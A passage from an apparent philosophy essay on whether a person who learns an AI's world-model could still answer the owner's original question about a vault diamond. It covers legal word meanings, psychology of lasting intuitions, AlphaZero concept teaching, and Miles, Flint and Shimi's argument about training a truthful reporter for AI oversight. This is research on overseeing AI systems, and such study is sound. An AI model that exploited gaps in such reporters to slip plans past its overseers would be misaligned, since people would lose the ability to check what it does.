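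In *Cetacean semantics*, Phillips argues that the case was about what the law meant by "fish oil", not whether whales are fish. Newspapers treated the verdict as a ruling on zoology, and one report, reprinted in Headliners Foundation's *Is the Whale a Fish?* (2018), joked that the whale had kept its throne as King of Fishes. The jury had two serious candidates for the law's meaning. The first was the oil trade's, under which Judd owed nothing. Nobody in the trade sold whale oil as fish oil, and one merchant said that the two were as different as molasses and sugar. The second was the everyday meaning. Ordinary New Yorkers called whales fish, and Maurice's lawyer argued that a law for the whole community should use words as the community does, which meant that Judd had to pay.

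Mitchill correctly placed whales in a classification based on anatomy, but his testimony supported neither reading. A merchant who believed that whales were fish would still have kept the two oils apart, and a juror who accepted all of Mitchill's anatomy could still think that the legislature had used "fish" in the everyday sense. The historian Burnett (2009) describes four groups with relevant knowledge of whales: ordinary New Yorkers, naturalists, whalemen and traders. Each group's account of what whales were was plausible and suited its own work and concerns.

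The purpose of the law doesn't clearly settle the case either. If the law was meant to stop fraud in fish liver oil, there was little reason to inspect whale oil. But in an 1840 passage that Phillips quotes, the philosopher William Whewell thought an intelligent judge would at once reject the plea that laws about fish don't apply to whales. His reason was that whales live in the water and people catch them much as they catch fish, which is what matters to a fishery.

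Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña think we feel pulled both ways because we have two models for such cases. The first is the word "dead". Doctors used to pronounce people dead whom they could have revived, and we say they were wrong, because everyone had always meant to refer to a condition that nobody recovers from. The second is the word "fruit". In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables under a tariff law, although botanists class them as fruit, and the ruling doesn't strike us as a mistake about plants. Experts can correct everyone about who is dead, but botany gives cooks no reason to treat tomatoes as fruit. The owner's question fits the first model when the danger is a glass fake, since the owner always meant to exclude fakes. The second model may fit better when the stone has been rebuilt.

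Judd asked for a new trial. The legislature was already considering a bill, and Riker waited for the result. The new law limited inspection to fish liver oil. Riker refused Judd's request. He reasoned that the old law must have covered whale oil, or there would have been no need to change it. The inference is weak, because legislatures also amend laws that courts have misread. Still, Judd had to pay. Maurice resigned, because the inspector's job was no longer worth much.

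The legislature had found a better question. "Is this fish liver oil?" fits the fraud more closely than "Is this fish oil?" and can be answered without deciding whether a whale is a fish. But the new wording applied only to later barrels, so it didn't help Judd, who had bought his under the old wording.

### Selling the stone or keeping it

Kocurek's account shows more exactly when a learner's answer serves the owner's purpose. Kocurek argues that whether a new concept changes the topic depends on which question people are discussing, and uses a model of questions from the philosopher David Lewis. In this model, a question divides all the possibilities into groups, putting two possibilities in the same group if the question has the same complete answer in both. A statement is on topic if, within each group, it is true in every possibility or false in every possibility.

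In the same 100 vault outcomes, the stone never left in 60, it is gone in 30, and a machine rebuilt it in 10. The owner might want to sell the stone to a buyer who cares only about its material and quality. Or it might be an heirloom, and the owner might want the very stone that a grandmother wore.

| Why the owner asks | Outcomes where the owner has what they want | Outcomes where they don't |
|---|---|---|
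| To sell the stone | 70 (never left or rebuilt) | 30 (gone) |
| To keep an heirloom | 60 (never left) | 40 (gone or rebuilt) |

The learner who goes by structure says yes in 70 outcomes. For the sale, the owner needs exactly this division, so the owner's question survives even if "diamond" has changed its meaning. For the heirloom, the learner's "yes" covers all 60 good outcomes and also 10 of the 40 bad ones. This division puts some bad outcomes under "yes" and the rest under "no", so it doesn't answer the owner's question. The learner's "no" is still useful, because the heirloom is gone in all 30 outcomes where the learner says it.

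The learner who judges by history has the opposite problem. That learner's answers are exactly right for the heirloom, but an owner who relied on them when selling would reject 10 saleable stones.

The view's main strength is that purpose can decide what the owner's words left open. But real purposes are rarely this simple. Many buyers care whether a diamond came out of the ground, so the stone's history can matter to a sale as well. An owner may also have several purposes at once, such as wearing the grandmother's stone and using it as security for a loan. After a machine has rebuilt the stone, the accurate answer might be yes for the loan and no for the heirloom.

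Learning can also change the purpose itself. An owner who comes to see objects as patterns of atoms may stop caring which stone the grandmother wore. The rebuilt stone then serves every purpose the owner has, and the owner can sincerely report that the question has survived and the answer is yes. But when the owner first asked the question, they wanted the stone the grandmother wore and would have reported its replacement to the police as a theft.

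## Whether people lose their earlier concepts when they learn new ones

An owner who has mastered the AI's ontology might use "diamond" in a new way and still remember exactly what they used to mean by it. Premise 5 of the case for replacement is that the learner answers in the sense the words have for them after learning. But a person who knows two senses can choose between them, just as someone who learns French can still answer questions in English. Psychologists have some evidence on whether people keep their earlier concepts, mostly from asking adults about things they misunderstood as children.

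### Two vocabularies in one head

Kuhn supplied much of the case for replacement, but he also replied to it by arguing that people can learn a language without being able to translate it. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) looked back on a claim he and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend had made twenty years earlier, that when the meanings of scientific terms change along with a theory, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Putnam objected, much as Davidson had, that Kuhn and Feyerabend then explained the very ideas they said we couldn't translate. Both men answered by distinguishing learning a language from translating it, as Sankey (1991) recounts in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*.

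Sankey thinks the answer is right. Whether we can translate a sentence depends on how two languages are related, particularly on whether one has words to match the other, but understanding the sentence depends only on how well someone knows the language it is in. Children learn their first language without translating it from anything, and fluent bilinguals can follow French without turning it into English. So a person can fully understand a French sentence even when English has no exact equivalent.

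One objection is that learning a theory isn't like learning a foreign language, since teachers explain most of the new terms in words the students already know. Sankey agrees that they differ, and concludes that the untranslatable part is a small region within a language everyone shares. This should help the vault's owner. They speak the same English about cameras and thieves before and after learning the AI's ontology, and they can use that English to discuss how the two senses of "diamond" differ.

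Kuhn argues in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that chemists in 1750 thought of water as essentially liquid, and that chemists did not accept until the 1780s that one substance could be a solid, a liquid or a gas. If a bucket holds 3 kg of ice and 2 kg of liquid water, it contains 2 kg of water in the 1750 sense and 5 kg in the modern sense, which counts all the H₂O. A historian of chemistry can give either answer. If the idealized learner is like this historian, they can still answer the owner's question in the sense the owner meant.

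But the historian has to know which answer the questioner wants. Kuhn thinks a person can add an old set of terms to a new one only by keeping the two apart and using them for different purposes. He compares the added terms to "grue", a word philosophers invented for things that are green if we examine them before a certain date and blue if we don't. We can understand "grue" and apply it correctly, but we don't use it to predict the colour of the next emerald. Everyone in the conversation also always has to know which set of terms is in use. When the owner asks, "Is the diamond in the vault?", nothing in the question indicates which sense of "diamond" to use, because both vocabularies contain the word.

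Kuhn describes how the meaning of a question may change if nobody keeps track. Suppose people discover an animal that lays eggs and suckles its young, and their concept of a mammal doesn't settle whether it is one. After a while they adopt a slightly different vocabulary in which they can say "Yes, the creature is a mammal". Kuhn points out that they are answering "a slightly altered question", because "mammal" no longer means what it did. They may well have known the old sense once, but they aren't using it in their answer.

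A learner who has to reconstruct the old concept from records of how they used the word faces a further problem, because the records may fit more than one concept. Kuhn imagines two physics students who learn the word "mass" in different ways. One learns it through Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and then discovers the law of gravity by observation. The other learns it through the law of gravity and then discovers the second law by observation. They agree about the mass of every object and accept both laws. Then astronomers find that the moon's orbit doesn't fit Newton's theory. The first student can consider changing the law of gravity but not the second law, which is part of what they mean by "mass". For the second student it is the other way round.

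The students had no reason to suspect a difference until then. Similarly, someone who relearns the owner's concept of "diamond" from old examples could agree with the owner in every ordinary case and still be wrong about the rebuilt stone.

A looser version of the reply is that people can add new concepts to their old ones without keeping two complete vocabularies. People who learn modern physics usually go on thinking about people, stones and tables rather than rebuilding their whole picture of the world out of particles. They use physics when it helps, for instance to work out how much radiation is dangerous. This lets them avoid an *ontological crisis*, in which an agent finds that its goals refer to things missing from its new model of the world. They can go on caring about pain, for example, without ever deciding which arrangements of particles count as pain.

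This is probably a fair description of how most of us cope, and it suggests that the owner's everyday concept of a diamond would survive a great deal of learning. But it works by putting off the hard questions. It doesn't help the learner with the rebuilt stone, where the everyday picture doesn't settle the case and someone has to decide how the atoms bear on it. It may also be incompatible with mastering the AI's ontology, if mastery means being able to think in that ontology and not just look things up in it.

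### Slow answers about clouds and plants

Kuhn remembered a lecture in which a block of ice slid across a sheet of glass. The demonstration helped him get rid of the intuition that things need a push to keep moving, and so acquire Newton's concept of force. Experiments over the last two decades suggest that people seldom lose such intuitions permanently.

In 2012, the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked students to judge statements about science as true or false as quickly as they could. Some statements agreed with intuition, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", while others had the same form but went against it, such as "the Earth revolves around the sun". According to Occidental College's *science fact or fiction*, the 150 undergraduates tested had all taken more than three college-level courses in mathematics and science, and the 200 statements covered topics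 from fractions to germs. The students were slower and less accurate on the counterintuitive statements. Shtulman concluded that scientific knowledge masks our first intuitions but doesn't replace them.

Pairing the statements matters because people take longer to read some sentences than others. The version in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024) uses the same phrase with 80 different subjects. "Bricks occupy space" is true and "numbers occupy space" is false, and both seem that way. "Air occupies space" is true but seems false, and "rainbows occupy space" is false but seems true. If people are slower on the last two, the wording can't easily explain it.

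Shtulman and Young tested whether they could remove the conflict. They first showed 100 students a picture for two seconds between statements. Before a statement about weight, some students saw a diagram of forces, and others saw dumbbells or bathroom scales. A third group saw no pictures. On average, students took 940 milliseconds to judge a statement correctly if it agreed with intuition and 1,064 if it didn't. The scientific pictures made them more accurate but no faster.

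In a second experiment, 138 students took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter. It corrected common mistakes, such as the idea that only things we can see or touch are material. On the topic they had studied, their accuracy on counterintuitive statements rose from 81 to 92 percent. The delay on these statements shrank slightly, from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but it shrank just as much on the topic they hadn't studied, so the cause was probably practice with the task. Shtulman and Young conclude that we can learn to favour the scientific answer but can't stop the intuitive one from coming to mind.

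The second experiment supports this better than the first. If the pictures worked by bringing the scientific meaning of "weight" to mind, they should have helped most with statements like "clouds have weight", where the scientific and everyday meanings give different answers. The tutorial helped significantly more with those statements than with the easy ones, but the pictures didn't.

Experts show the same pattern. In *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) asked people to decide quickly whether things were alive. Undergraduates had more trouble with plants than with animals, and more trouble with rivers and other natural or moving things than with artifacts that stay still. Biology professors had less trouble with plants than the students did, but still more than with animals. Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology* reported that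 the professors were not much better than the students on clouds and rivers.

In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Kelemen, Rottman and Seston asked students, scientists and humanities professors to judge statements that give natural things a purpose, such as "the earth has an ozone layer to protect it from UV light". Some people had to answer very fast and others had as long as they liked. Summarizing the results, Rottman (2017) reports that all the groups, including the physicists, chemists and geologists, accepted many more of these statements under time pressure. Their answers to control statements showed no comparable change.

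The old intuitions also last a long time. Shtulman and Harrington, in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, compared 104 adults averaging about 20 years old with 48 averaging about 65. The older adults still showed a conflict between intuition and science more than four decades after learning the science. Science professors showed it too, though they were more accurate than non-scientists.

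Shtulman and Young caution that none of the studies of experts show how people perform on the exact subject they have spent their careers on. A physicist who works on string theory may think about moss and ozone no more often than anyone else, and a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may rarely wonder whether plants are alive. The idealized learner, by contrast, would presumably have practised the AI's ontology on the things the owner asks about.

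Brain evidence suggests that people reach the scientific answer by suppressing their earlier, intuitive one. When adults answer counterintuitive questions correctly, scans show more activity in areas linked to noticing errors and suppressing responses. People with Alzheimer's disease, who often lose the ability to suppress responses, return to childhood answers even when they have plenty of time to respond. *How Children’s Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* notes that such patients explicitly define life in terms of motion. Their earlier concept of life has outlasted the one they learned at school.

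### What survives

When a correct answer comes an eighth of a second late, the delay shows that something interfered, but not that it was a concept. A student who hesitates over whether the earth orbits the sun probably means the same by "orbits" as an astronomer does, and is slowed by an old belief that the earth stays still. The scientists who accepted that the ozone layer has a purpose also used "ozone" in the usual sense, but were mistaken about ozone itself. Neither case shows whether a learner could still ask the original question.

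"Weight" is a better case for the two-vocabularies view. Shtulman and Young suggest that "clouds have weight" brings two senses to mind. In the scientific sense everything material has weight, but in the everyday sense only things that feel heavy do, and clouds don't feel heavy. A student who presses "false" may therefore be answering the everyday question correctly. The experiment counts this as an error because it allows the statement only its scientific sense. The idealized-learner definition likewise allows the owner's question only one sense.

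"Alive" may be similar, since in ordinary speech it often covers only people and animals. Children who seem to leave plants out will readily group them with animals if the question uses a less ambiguous word. This somewhat weakens Carey's evidence from "alive", because some of the children may have had the adult concept and attached it to other words. Adults may keep the old sense simply because they hear other people use it every day. An owner who goes on living among jewellers and insurers would also hear the old sense of "diamond" every day, but one who spends decades alone with the AI's model might not.

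Even where an old concept survives, the experiments show only that it slowed participants down when they were trying to give the scientific answer. The reply to premise 5 requires that learners be able to take up the old concept when asked and apply it correctly to cases that never came up before the learning. To test this, someone would have to record children's verdicts about some odd cases, wait until they had learned the science, and then ask them to judge the same cases using the old concept. None of these experiments did that. The historian who reads Priestley is better evidence that people can use an abandoned concept deliberately, but historians spend years on it and have the old texts to correct them.

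The results also suggest the opposite danger. We invoke the idealized learner because a fake won't fool them. But if the old ways of judging never go away, someone who knows everything about a fake diamond may still be inclined to call it a diamond because it looks like one. With enough time they would presumably correct themselves, as most of the professors did. But then the learner has to suppress the old way of thinking to get the facts right, and also keep it available to know what the question was.

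### Whether the learner would notice

A person with two senses of a word can choose between them only if they know there are two. Research on memory and judgment gives reasons to doubt that people would notice a gradual change in how they use a word.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. For some participants, blue dots gradually became rare. These people began to call dots blue that they had called purple earlier. They did so even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become less common, or asked them to stay consistent and offered to pay them for it. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

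This study shows that people can fail to keep a category fixed even when they are trying to, but nobody in it learned a new ontology, so it doesn't show what learning does to concepts. How far the finding applies to the vault depends on whether the word in question has gradual boundaries. Blue shades into purple and a stern face shades into a threatening one, but no series of stones runs gradually from diamond to glass. "Harm" is much more like "threatening" than like "diamond". If an AI prevents nearly all serious injuries, the people who judge its work may start to count things as harm that they would once have ignored, and honestly report that their standard hasn't changed.

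People can fail to notice that their views have changed because they misremember what they used to think. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes of the trips were. Later they asked the same people to recall their estimates. *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975) reports that people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they now believed had happened. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*.

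Chalmers's test for a change of meaning compares the owner's confidence before and after the learning, and hindsight bias would distort the earlier figure if the owner had to supply it from memory. An owner who now thinks a rebuilt stone is a different diamond may remember always having had doubts about rebuilt stones. The two figures will then look closer than they are, and the test may miss the change. A written record from before the learning would avoid this problem.

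Experts are also poor judges of people who know less. In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would take to do a task. The most expert made the worst predictions because they underestimated how hard beginners would find it, and techniques meant to correct this had little effect on them. This is some reason to distrust a learner's account of what the owner had in mind. But predicting how long a beginner will take is different from knowing what a beginner means by a word, and the learner has the advantage of having been that beginner. The case of Carey's mother, who found out that her son meant something else by "baby" only when she asked about worms, is closer to the problem, although it is a single example.

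### Grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero

All the learners so far acquired concepts from other people. The best-known evidence on learning concepts from a machine comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Schut and colleagues looked inside the program for concepts that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters attempted positions that illustrated a concept, saw the moves AlphaZero would choose, and then attempted new positions. All four did better on the new positions.

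Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, take this to show that the concepts were alien but learnable. This gives some hope that a human could master an AI's ontology, but we learn much less from it about whether they would still be answering the original question afterwards, because the rules of chess fix what that question means. Whatever a grandmaster learns from AlphaZero, "Can White force checkmate from here?" means what it meant before. The question also has a definite answer, so we can tell whether a grandmaster who changes their mind has improved.

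However, the rules of chess don't define every concept that players use. Players developed the concept of king safety themselves, and someone who has studied AlphaZero's games might start calling a king safe when it looks exposed. They might have learned that such kings are safer than people thought, or they might now mean something different by "safe". The grandmasters' success in finding AlphaZero's moves doesn't show which of these happened. Comparing players' judgments of king safety before and after the teaching, along with their reasons, would be a small test of what happens to a human concept when someone learns from a machine.

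The concepts were also relatively easy to teach. Schut and colleagues deliberately looked for teachable concepts, and they chose some of the strongest players in the world, all winners of some world title. Hewitt and colleagues explain this choice with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what is just beyond their present ability. Such a study would leave out concepts like the one behind a famous move by AlphaGo, a relative of AlphaZero. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol astonished experts, and Hewitt and colleagues say that nobody has yet understood the general concept behind it.

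The study tested people on machine concepts close to their own, in a game where the human and machine concepts of the board, the pieces and the aim already matched. The Florentine Experimenters' concept of heat was further from ours than that. An AI whose model of the world contained nothing like an object, the sort of case the argument for replacement is about, would be further away still. None of the experiments with schoolchildren, professors or grandmasters comes close to that case, so they can't show whether old concepts would survive such learning.

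### A separate word for the machine's concept

If "diamond" might acquire a second sense without anyone noticing, one precaution is to give that sense a different word. Hewitt and colleagues recommend this for a related reason. They assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently, and think we overlook this difference more easily when we use our existing words. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a neural network whose activity roughly tracked whether text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write the machine's concept as "sentiment" with a small M, to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't discovered.

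The vault's owner could do the same. The learner would use "diamond" for what the owner meant and "diamond" with an M for the category in the AI's model, and would have to say which one an answer was about. This would meet Kuhn's condition that everyone know which set of terms is in use.

Hewitt and colleagues also show that such words can work in practice. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they trained the list for each new word without changing the rest of the model. Two of the words stood for human concepts, one for how long an answer should be and one for variety. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good answer. People can then use the new words in ordinary sentences.

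Working out what a machine's word means is harder. Hewitt, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, describes teaching a small model called Gemma a new word using very short, single-sentence answers, then asking it for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack", which the researchers thought was wrong until they asked the model for a "lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe. It replied with little more than a list: mascarpone, coffee, ladyfingers, repeat. This was closer to the style of the training examples than its answer when asked for a single sentence.

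Nobody reading the ordinary English word "lack" would have guessed its effect inside the model. The researchers discovered it by using the word and looking at the result. A learner's words may need to be tested the same way. If the learner says they are using "diamond" in the owner's sense, the owner can check by asking about stones whose status the owner already knows. As with Kuhn's two physics students, though, this will only reveal differences that show up in ordinary cases.

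Learning a new word may also change how people use the old one. Kuhn thought that when people change how they use one word, they usually change how they use related words. Someone who has a special word for the AI's category may begin to use "diamond" for whatever that category leaves out, which is not what the owner used it for. Hewitt and colleagues hope that the new words will grow into a joint human-machine language. Kuhn (2014), in posthumously published remarks on the philosopher Richard Rorty, considered something similar for two human cultures. He thought that they had no neutral language available, so people had to speak one side's language or the other's, or wait for a pidgin to develop, which would belong to yet another culture. An owner who asked about the diamond in such a joint language might get a clear answer to a question that neither the owner nor the AI had started with.

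## Whether extending "harm" to new cases is a value judgment

A learner might remember the old concept of harm perfectly and use it deliberately, yet find that it doesn't cover a new case. Someone then has to extend the concept, and it isn't obvious that the facts determine how.

Extending "harm" to a new case often requires new facts rather than a new value judgment. Many people once thought the lead in paint and petrol was harmless, and changed their minds when researchers found that it damages children's brains. They already counted brain damage as harm, so they only had to learn what lead does.

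Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, argues in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* that once a situation is strange enough, the facts alone can't settle whether a human concept applies to it. He is challenging a hope behind much of the work on eliciting latent knowledge, that developers can avoid the hard problem of teaching an AI human values by teaching it only human concepts. They would collect many situations and record the true answers to value-neutral questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", but never to questions such as "Should we go ahead with this plan?" A reporter trained on these answers would tell people what a plan will do, and people would use their own values to decide whether to allow it.

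Miles objects that people revise their concepts when they meet something new enough, in ways that depend on their values, which the record omits by design. A system could therefore learn exactly what people mean by a word today and still be unable to predict how they would extend it.

Alex Flint, who worked on the argument with Miles, gives an example from a paragliding event where the organisers had legal and practical reasons for separating licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the required licence. The organisers could sensibly have classified this pilot in several ways, and they chose according to their goals. One could object that "licensed" never changed its meaning, since the visitor plainly had no licence, and that the organisers only had to decide whether licences were what they cared about. But someone who had seen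 only their earlier lists of pilots couldn't have told whether they cared about licences or experience, because until then the two groups had differed in both.

### An oracle built from easy questions

Flint, Adam Shimi and Miles tried to formalize the argument. They supposed that someone had found an automatic way to train a good reporter from easy cases, and asked what else that would make possible.

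Take a question with a yes-or-no answer. Let $T$ be the set of cases where the true answer is yes, $E$ the easy cases that people can judge perfectly, and $R$ the cases where the trained reporter answers yes. They required two guarantees:

- **Safety:** $R \subseteq T$. The reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no, though it may answer no when the true answer is yes.
- **Generalization:** $R \not\subseteq E$. The reporter answers yes in at least one case that isn't easy.

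A reporter can trivially meet either guarantee alone, by always answering no to be safe or always answering yes to generalize. If it meets both, any new yes is certain to be right, so the developers can add that case to the easy ones and train again. The next reporter has to find at least one more yes, which they can also add. If they can always find a predictor that has computed something useful for the next step, the process can stop only when the reporter answers every case correctly.

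The 100 vault outcomes show why this is odd. The stone never left in 60 of them. Suppose people can judge 40 of those, but the AI's plans are too complicated to follow in the other 20. Each round adds at least one of the 20 to the cases where the reporter answers yes, so after at most 20 rounds it answers yes in all 60, and it never answers yes to any of the 30 thefts. In the remaining 10 outcomes, a machine rebuilt the stone. The process has to continue until it includes these if the right answer for them is yes, and stop at 60 if it is no, but the owner's labels on the easy cases are the same either way.

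Flint, Shimi and Miles found this result strange. They think extending "diamond" to deeply unfamiliar cases means asking whether the extension is good enough for our purposes, so the reporter would need a lot of information about those purposes. But the developers gave it only objective facts. Flint, Shimi and Miles suspected that no method could meet both guarantees, but they found no contradiction and didn't prove it impossible. They also didn't show that the process would ever reach its resting point.

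One commenter suggested a shorter route to an impossibility proof. Suppose two people would label every easy case the same way but disagree about a later one, as the two learners do about rebuilt stones. A method given only the labels can't distinguish between the two people, so to be safe it must answer no. One of the three replied that this argument would also imply that ordinary machine learning is impossible. Photographs labelled "cat" and "dog" fit countless other distinctions too, but in practice programs learn the intended one. That is a fair point about sorting photographs, but the commenter's argument is about a guarantee of never being wrong, which those programs don't have.

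Other commenters objected to the repetition because small errors add up. If each new yes independently had a 99 percent chance of being right, a run of 100 would contain no mistakes only about 37 percent of the time. The three accepted that perfect accuracy was unrealistic and that they would probably have to weaken the safety guarantee. A program can also keep improving forever without gaining the ability it lacks. Suppose a program can tell whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, but only if the essay is short. Its developers let it delete one blank space from the end of an essay that is slightly too long, then two, then three. It handles more essays each time, but never learns to understand any text it couldn't understand before.

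These objections make it unlikely that a real reporter would become an oracle. They don't affect Miles's original claim, which is about the information in the labels, and that information stays the same however often someone trains on them.

### A mirror-image dog

Several commenters thought the strange cases did not belong in the set. Flint, Shimi and Miles had considered only questions with objective answers, and the question about the rebuilt stone may not have one. A reporter could call such cases ambiguous, and an AI choosing among plans could pick one in which the stone plainly stays where it is. One commenter argued that we can make sure nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding whether every possible arrangement of molecules is a person. Another pointed out that in many cases people can't work out whether the diamond is there, even though it is clear what that would mean. Those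 seem to be the cases that mainly worry people who work on the problem.

The reply was that a reporter needs to know about our values to recognise where the clear cases end. Suppose a robot surgeon plans an operation that turns a pet dog's whole body into its mirror image. Many molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, and an animal's body can generally use only one of the two. The mirrored dog would look healthy, but it couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness would be baffled, because even an autopsy would show normal organs.

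If a machine turns the diamond into its mirror image instead, the result is still diamond, and the owner has lost nothing they care about. So a reporter would have to learn that moving or rotating is safe for both dogs and diamonds, but mirroring is safe only for diamonds. These are all simple geometric changes, and geometry alone doesn't reveal which one is dangerous. Developers could tell the reporter to refuse every question about mirror images. Flint, Shimi and Miles would accept that refusal, but think similar examples would soon turn up. If the reporter refused to judge any sophisticated plan, its developers would lose out to competitors who cared less about safety.

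The commenters seem to be right about the vault. An owner cares about few of a diamond's properties, and most thefts count as theft on any view. "Healthy" is harder, though the dog example doesn't quite show why. Anyone who knows that the dog will starve will agree that something has gone wrong, so an idealized learner who understood molecular handedness would warn the owner. But suppose a factory could make mirror-image dog food. The dog might then live as long as any other but depend on a single supplier for every meal. Learning more chemistry wouldn't tell us whether to call that dog healthy.

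The learner also differs from the reporter in having values. Flint, Shimi and Miles discuss a similar learner, a copy of a human mind that runs on a computer and studies the AI's model. If physics turned out to be fundamentally different from what we thought, the copy could still answer "Is there a diamond in the vault?", but it would have to adapt its concept of a diamond, using its values to choose the most reasonable way. They think the original human could trust the answer because the two share values. By the same reasoning, the vault's owner can trust how the learner extends a concept only if learning the AI's ontology hasn't changed the learner's values.

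### Persons made of parts

Learning what a thing is made of can strain the values we attach to it, as when Yudkowsky asks on Arbital whether a chimpanzee is a person. Chimpanzees have some of the parts of a human mind, such as empathy and the ability to reason about how to reach a goal, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and lack recursive language, in which one phrase can contain another of the same kind.

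Chimpanzees are persons if planning and empathy are enough to make a person, but not if a person must have recursive language. Newborn babies don't have recursive language either, so counting them as persons would then require a separate argument.

Yudkowsky also suggests that restating a concept in a new ontology and deciding its odd cases may be separate problems. If carbon had only one isotope, an AI built to make diamonds would still have to find the carbon atoms in its new physics, but it wouldn't have to decide whether carbon-14 counts. This seems right, and it narrows Miles's claim. We can restate a concept in a new ontology without relying much on our values, as long as the new ontology still groups all the old cases together. Our values matter when it reveals cases with some of the features we cared about but not others.

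### The widening of "bullying"

People have extended concepts of harm many times without help from AI. In *Concept Creep* (2016), which introduced the term, the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychology's concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice had expanded to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones.

In the 1970s, according to *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression among children, aimed at someone less powerful. Psychologists later applied the term to adults at work, to shunning and to intimidation online. They also began to include acts that were unintentional, happened only once, or targeted someone of equal or greater power.

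Some extensions of "bullying" needed no new judgment about what matters. A child who sends a weaker classmate cruel messages online every night meets the 1970s definition, although nobody then had the internet in mind. Dropping the word "repeated" from that definition did require a new judgment. Psychologists might have had a factual reason, such as evidence that one incident can hurt as much as several, but someone still had to decide how much hurt was enough to count as bullying.

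*A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) summarizes later searches for concept creep in large collections of text. The concepts of addiction, bullying and trauma broadened within academic psychology. Researchers measured the downward spread by checking whether a word had moved into less emotionally intense contexts, and got mixed results for anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma. The evidence for the outward spread is therefore better.

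Text can show that a concept has widened, but not whether people's values caused the change. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* (McGrath and Haslam, 2020) compared people instead. McGrath and Haslam wrote 40 short stories and asked people how strongly they agreed that each was an example of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice or trauma. In one, a woman sees two African American men walking toward her in a shopping mall and, without realizing it, clutches her purse and walks a bit faster.

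The 301 American participants all read the same facts, but those who put more weight on harm in their moral judgments tended to accept more of the stories as examples (a correlation of 0.44), as did those who were more politically liberal (0.40). A general tendency to use broad categories, such as calling chess a sport or yeast an animal, correlated less strongly with accepting the stories (0.22).

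This is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence that people's values are connected to where they draw the line. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people, and among 339 Australian students the correlation with liberalism was just 0.16. Seeing harm in more places could also make people care about it more, rather than the other way around. McGrath and Haslam had expected the older Americans to have narrower concepts than the younger ones if people keep the definitions they grew up with, but the older group's concepts weren't significantly narrower.

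McGrath and Haslam describe two popular accounts of the growing attention to harm. People on the political left often say that society has noticed suffering it used to ignore, and people on the right often say that society has become oversensitive. The first account implies that psychologists have learned something about harm, and the second that they have lowered the threshold for what counts as harm. The change may also be less deliberate than either account implies, since Levari and colleagues found that people widen a category when clear examples become rare.

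Widening a concept can change the facts it describes. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* discusses the hypothesis that people who learn to see their troubles as signs of a disorder suffer more from them. Reported rates of disorder then rise, which prompts campaigns that teach more people to see their troubles this way. The same shift may also help doctors detect real disorders and make people less ashamed of them. Anyone deciding how broadly to use "disorder" has to weigh these effects, and measuring them doesn't determine how much each should count.

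### Did doctors find out when people die?

Doctors and lawmakers have had to extend the word "dead" to new cases too, even though it seems much more factual than "harm". For most of history, a person's heart, lungs and brain stopped working within minutes of one another, so it hardly mattered which defined death. Mechanical ventilators changed this by keeping blood and oxygen moving in patients whose brains had permanently failed.

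*A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), a report by an ad hoc committee of the Harvard Medical School, proposed treating irreversible coma as "a new criterion for death". The patient had to show no response even to intense pain, no movement or unaided breathing, and no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the diagnosis, and doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. The committee gave two reasons for the change. These patients were a great burden on their families, on hospitals and on others who needed the beds, and the old criteria caused controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants.

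American courts treated death as a question of fact with a settled answer. The committee describes a 1958 Arkansas case in which a car crash killed a husband at once and left his wife in a coma for 17 days. A petitioner offered medical evidence that the two had died at the same time, but the court refused to consider it because "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead".

The law soon changed. Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, describes the case of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who suffered a brain haemorrhage in Virginia in May 1968. Surgeons removed his heart for a transplant without his family's consent. The family sued for wrongful death, and the surgeons won in 1972 on the grounds that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was already dead. No American court had accepted that standard before, though Kansas had written it into a statute in 1970 at the request of a transplant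 programme. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law from 1980, people are dead if they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. The act is now law in 37 states.

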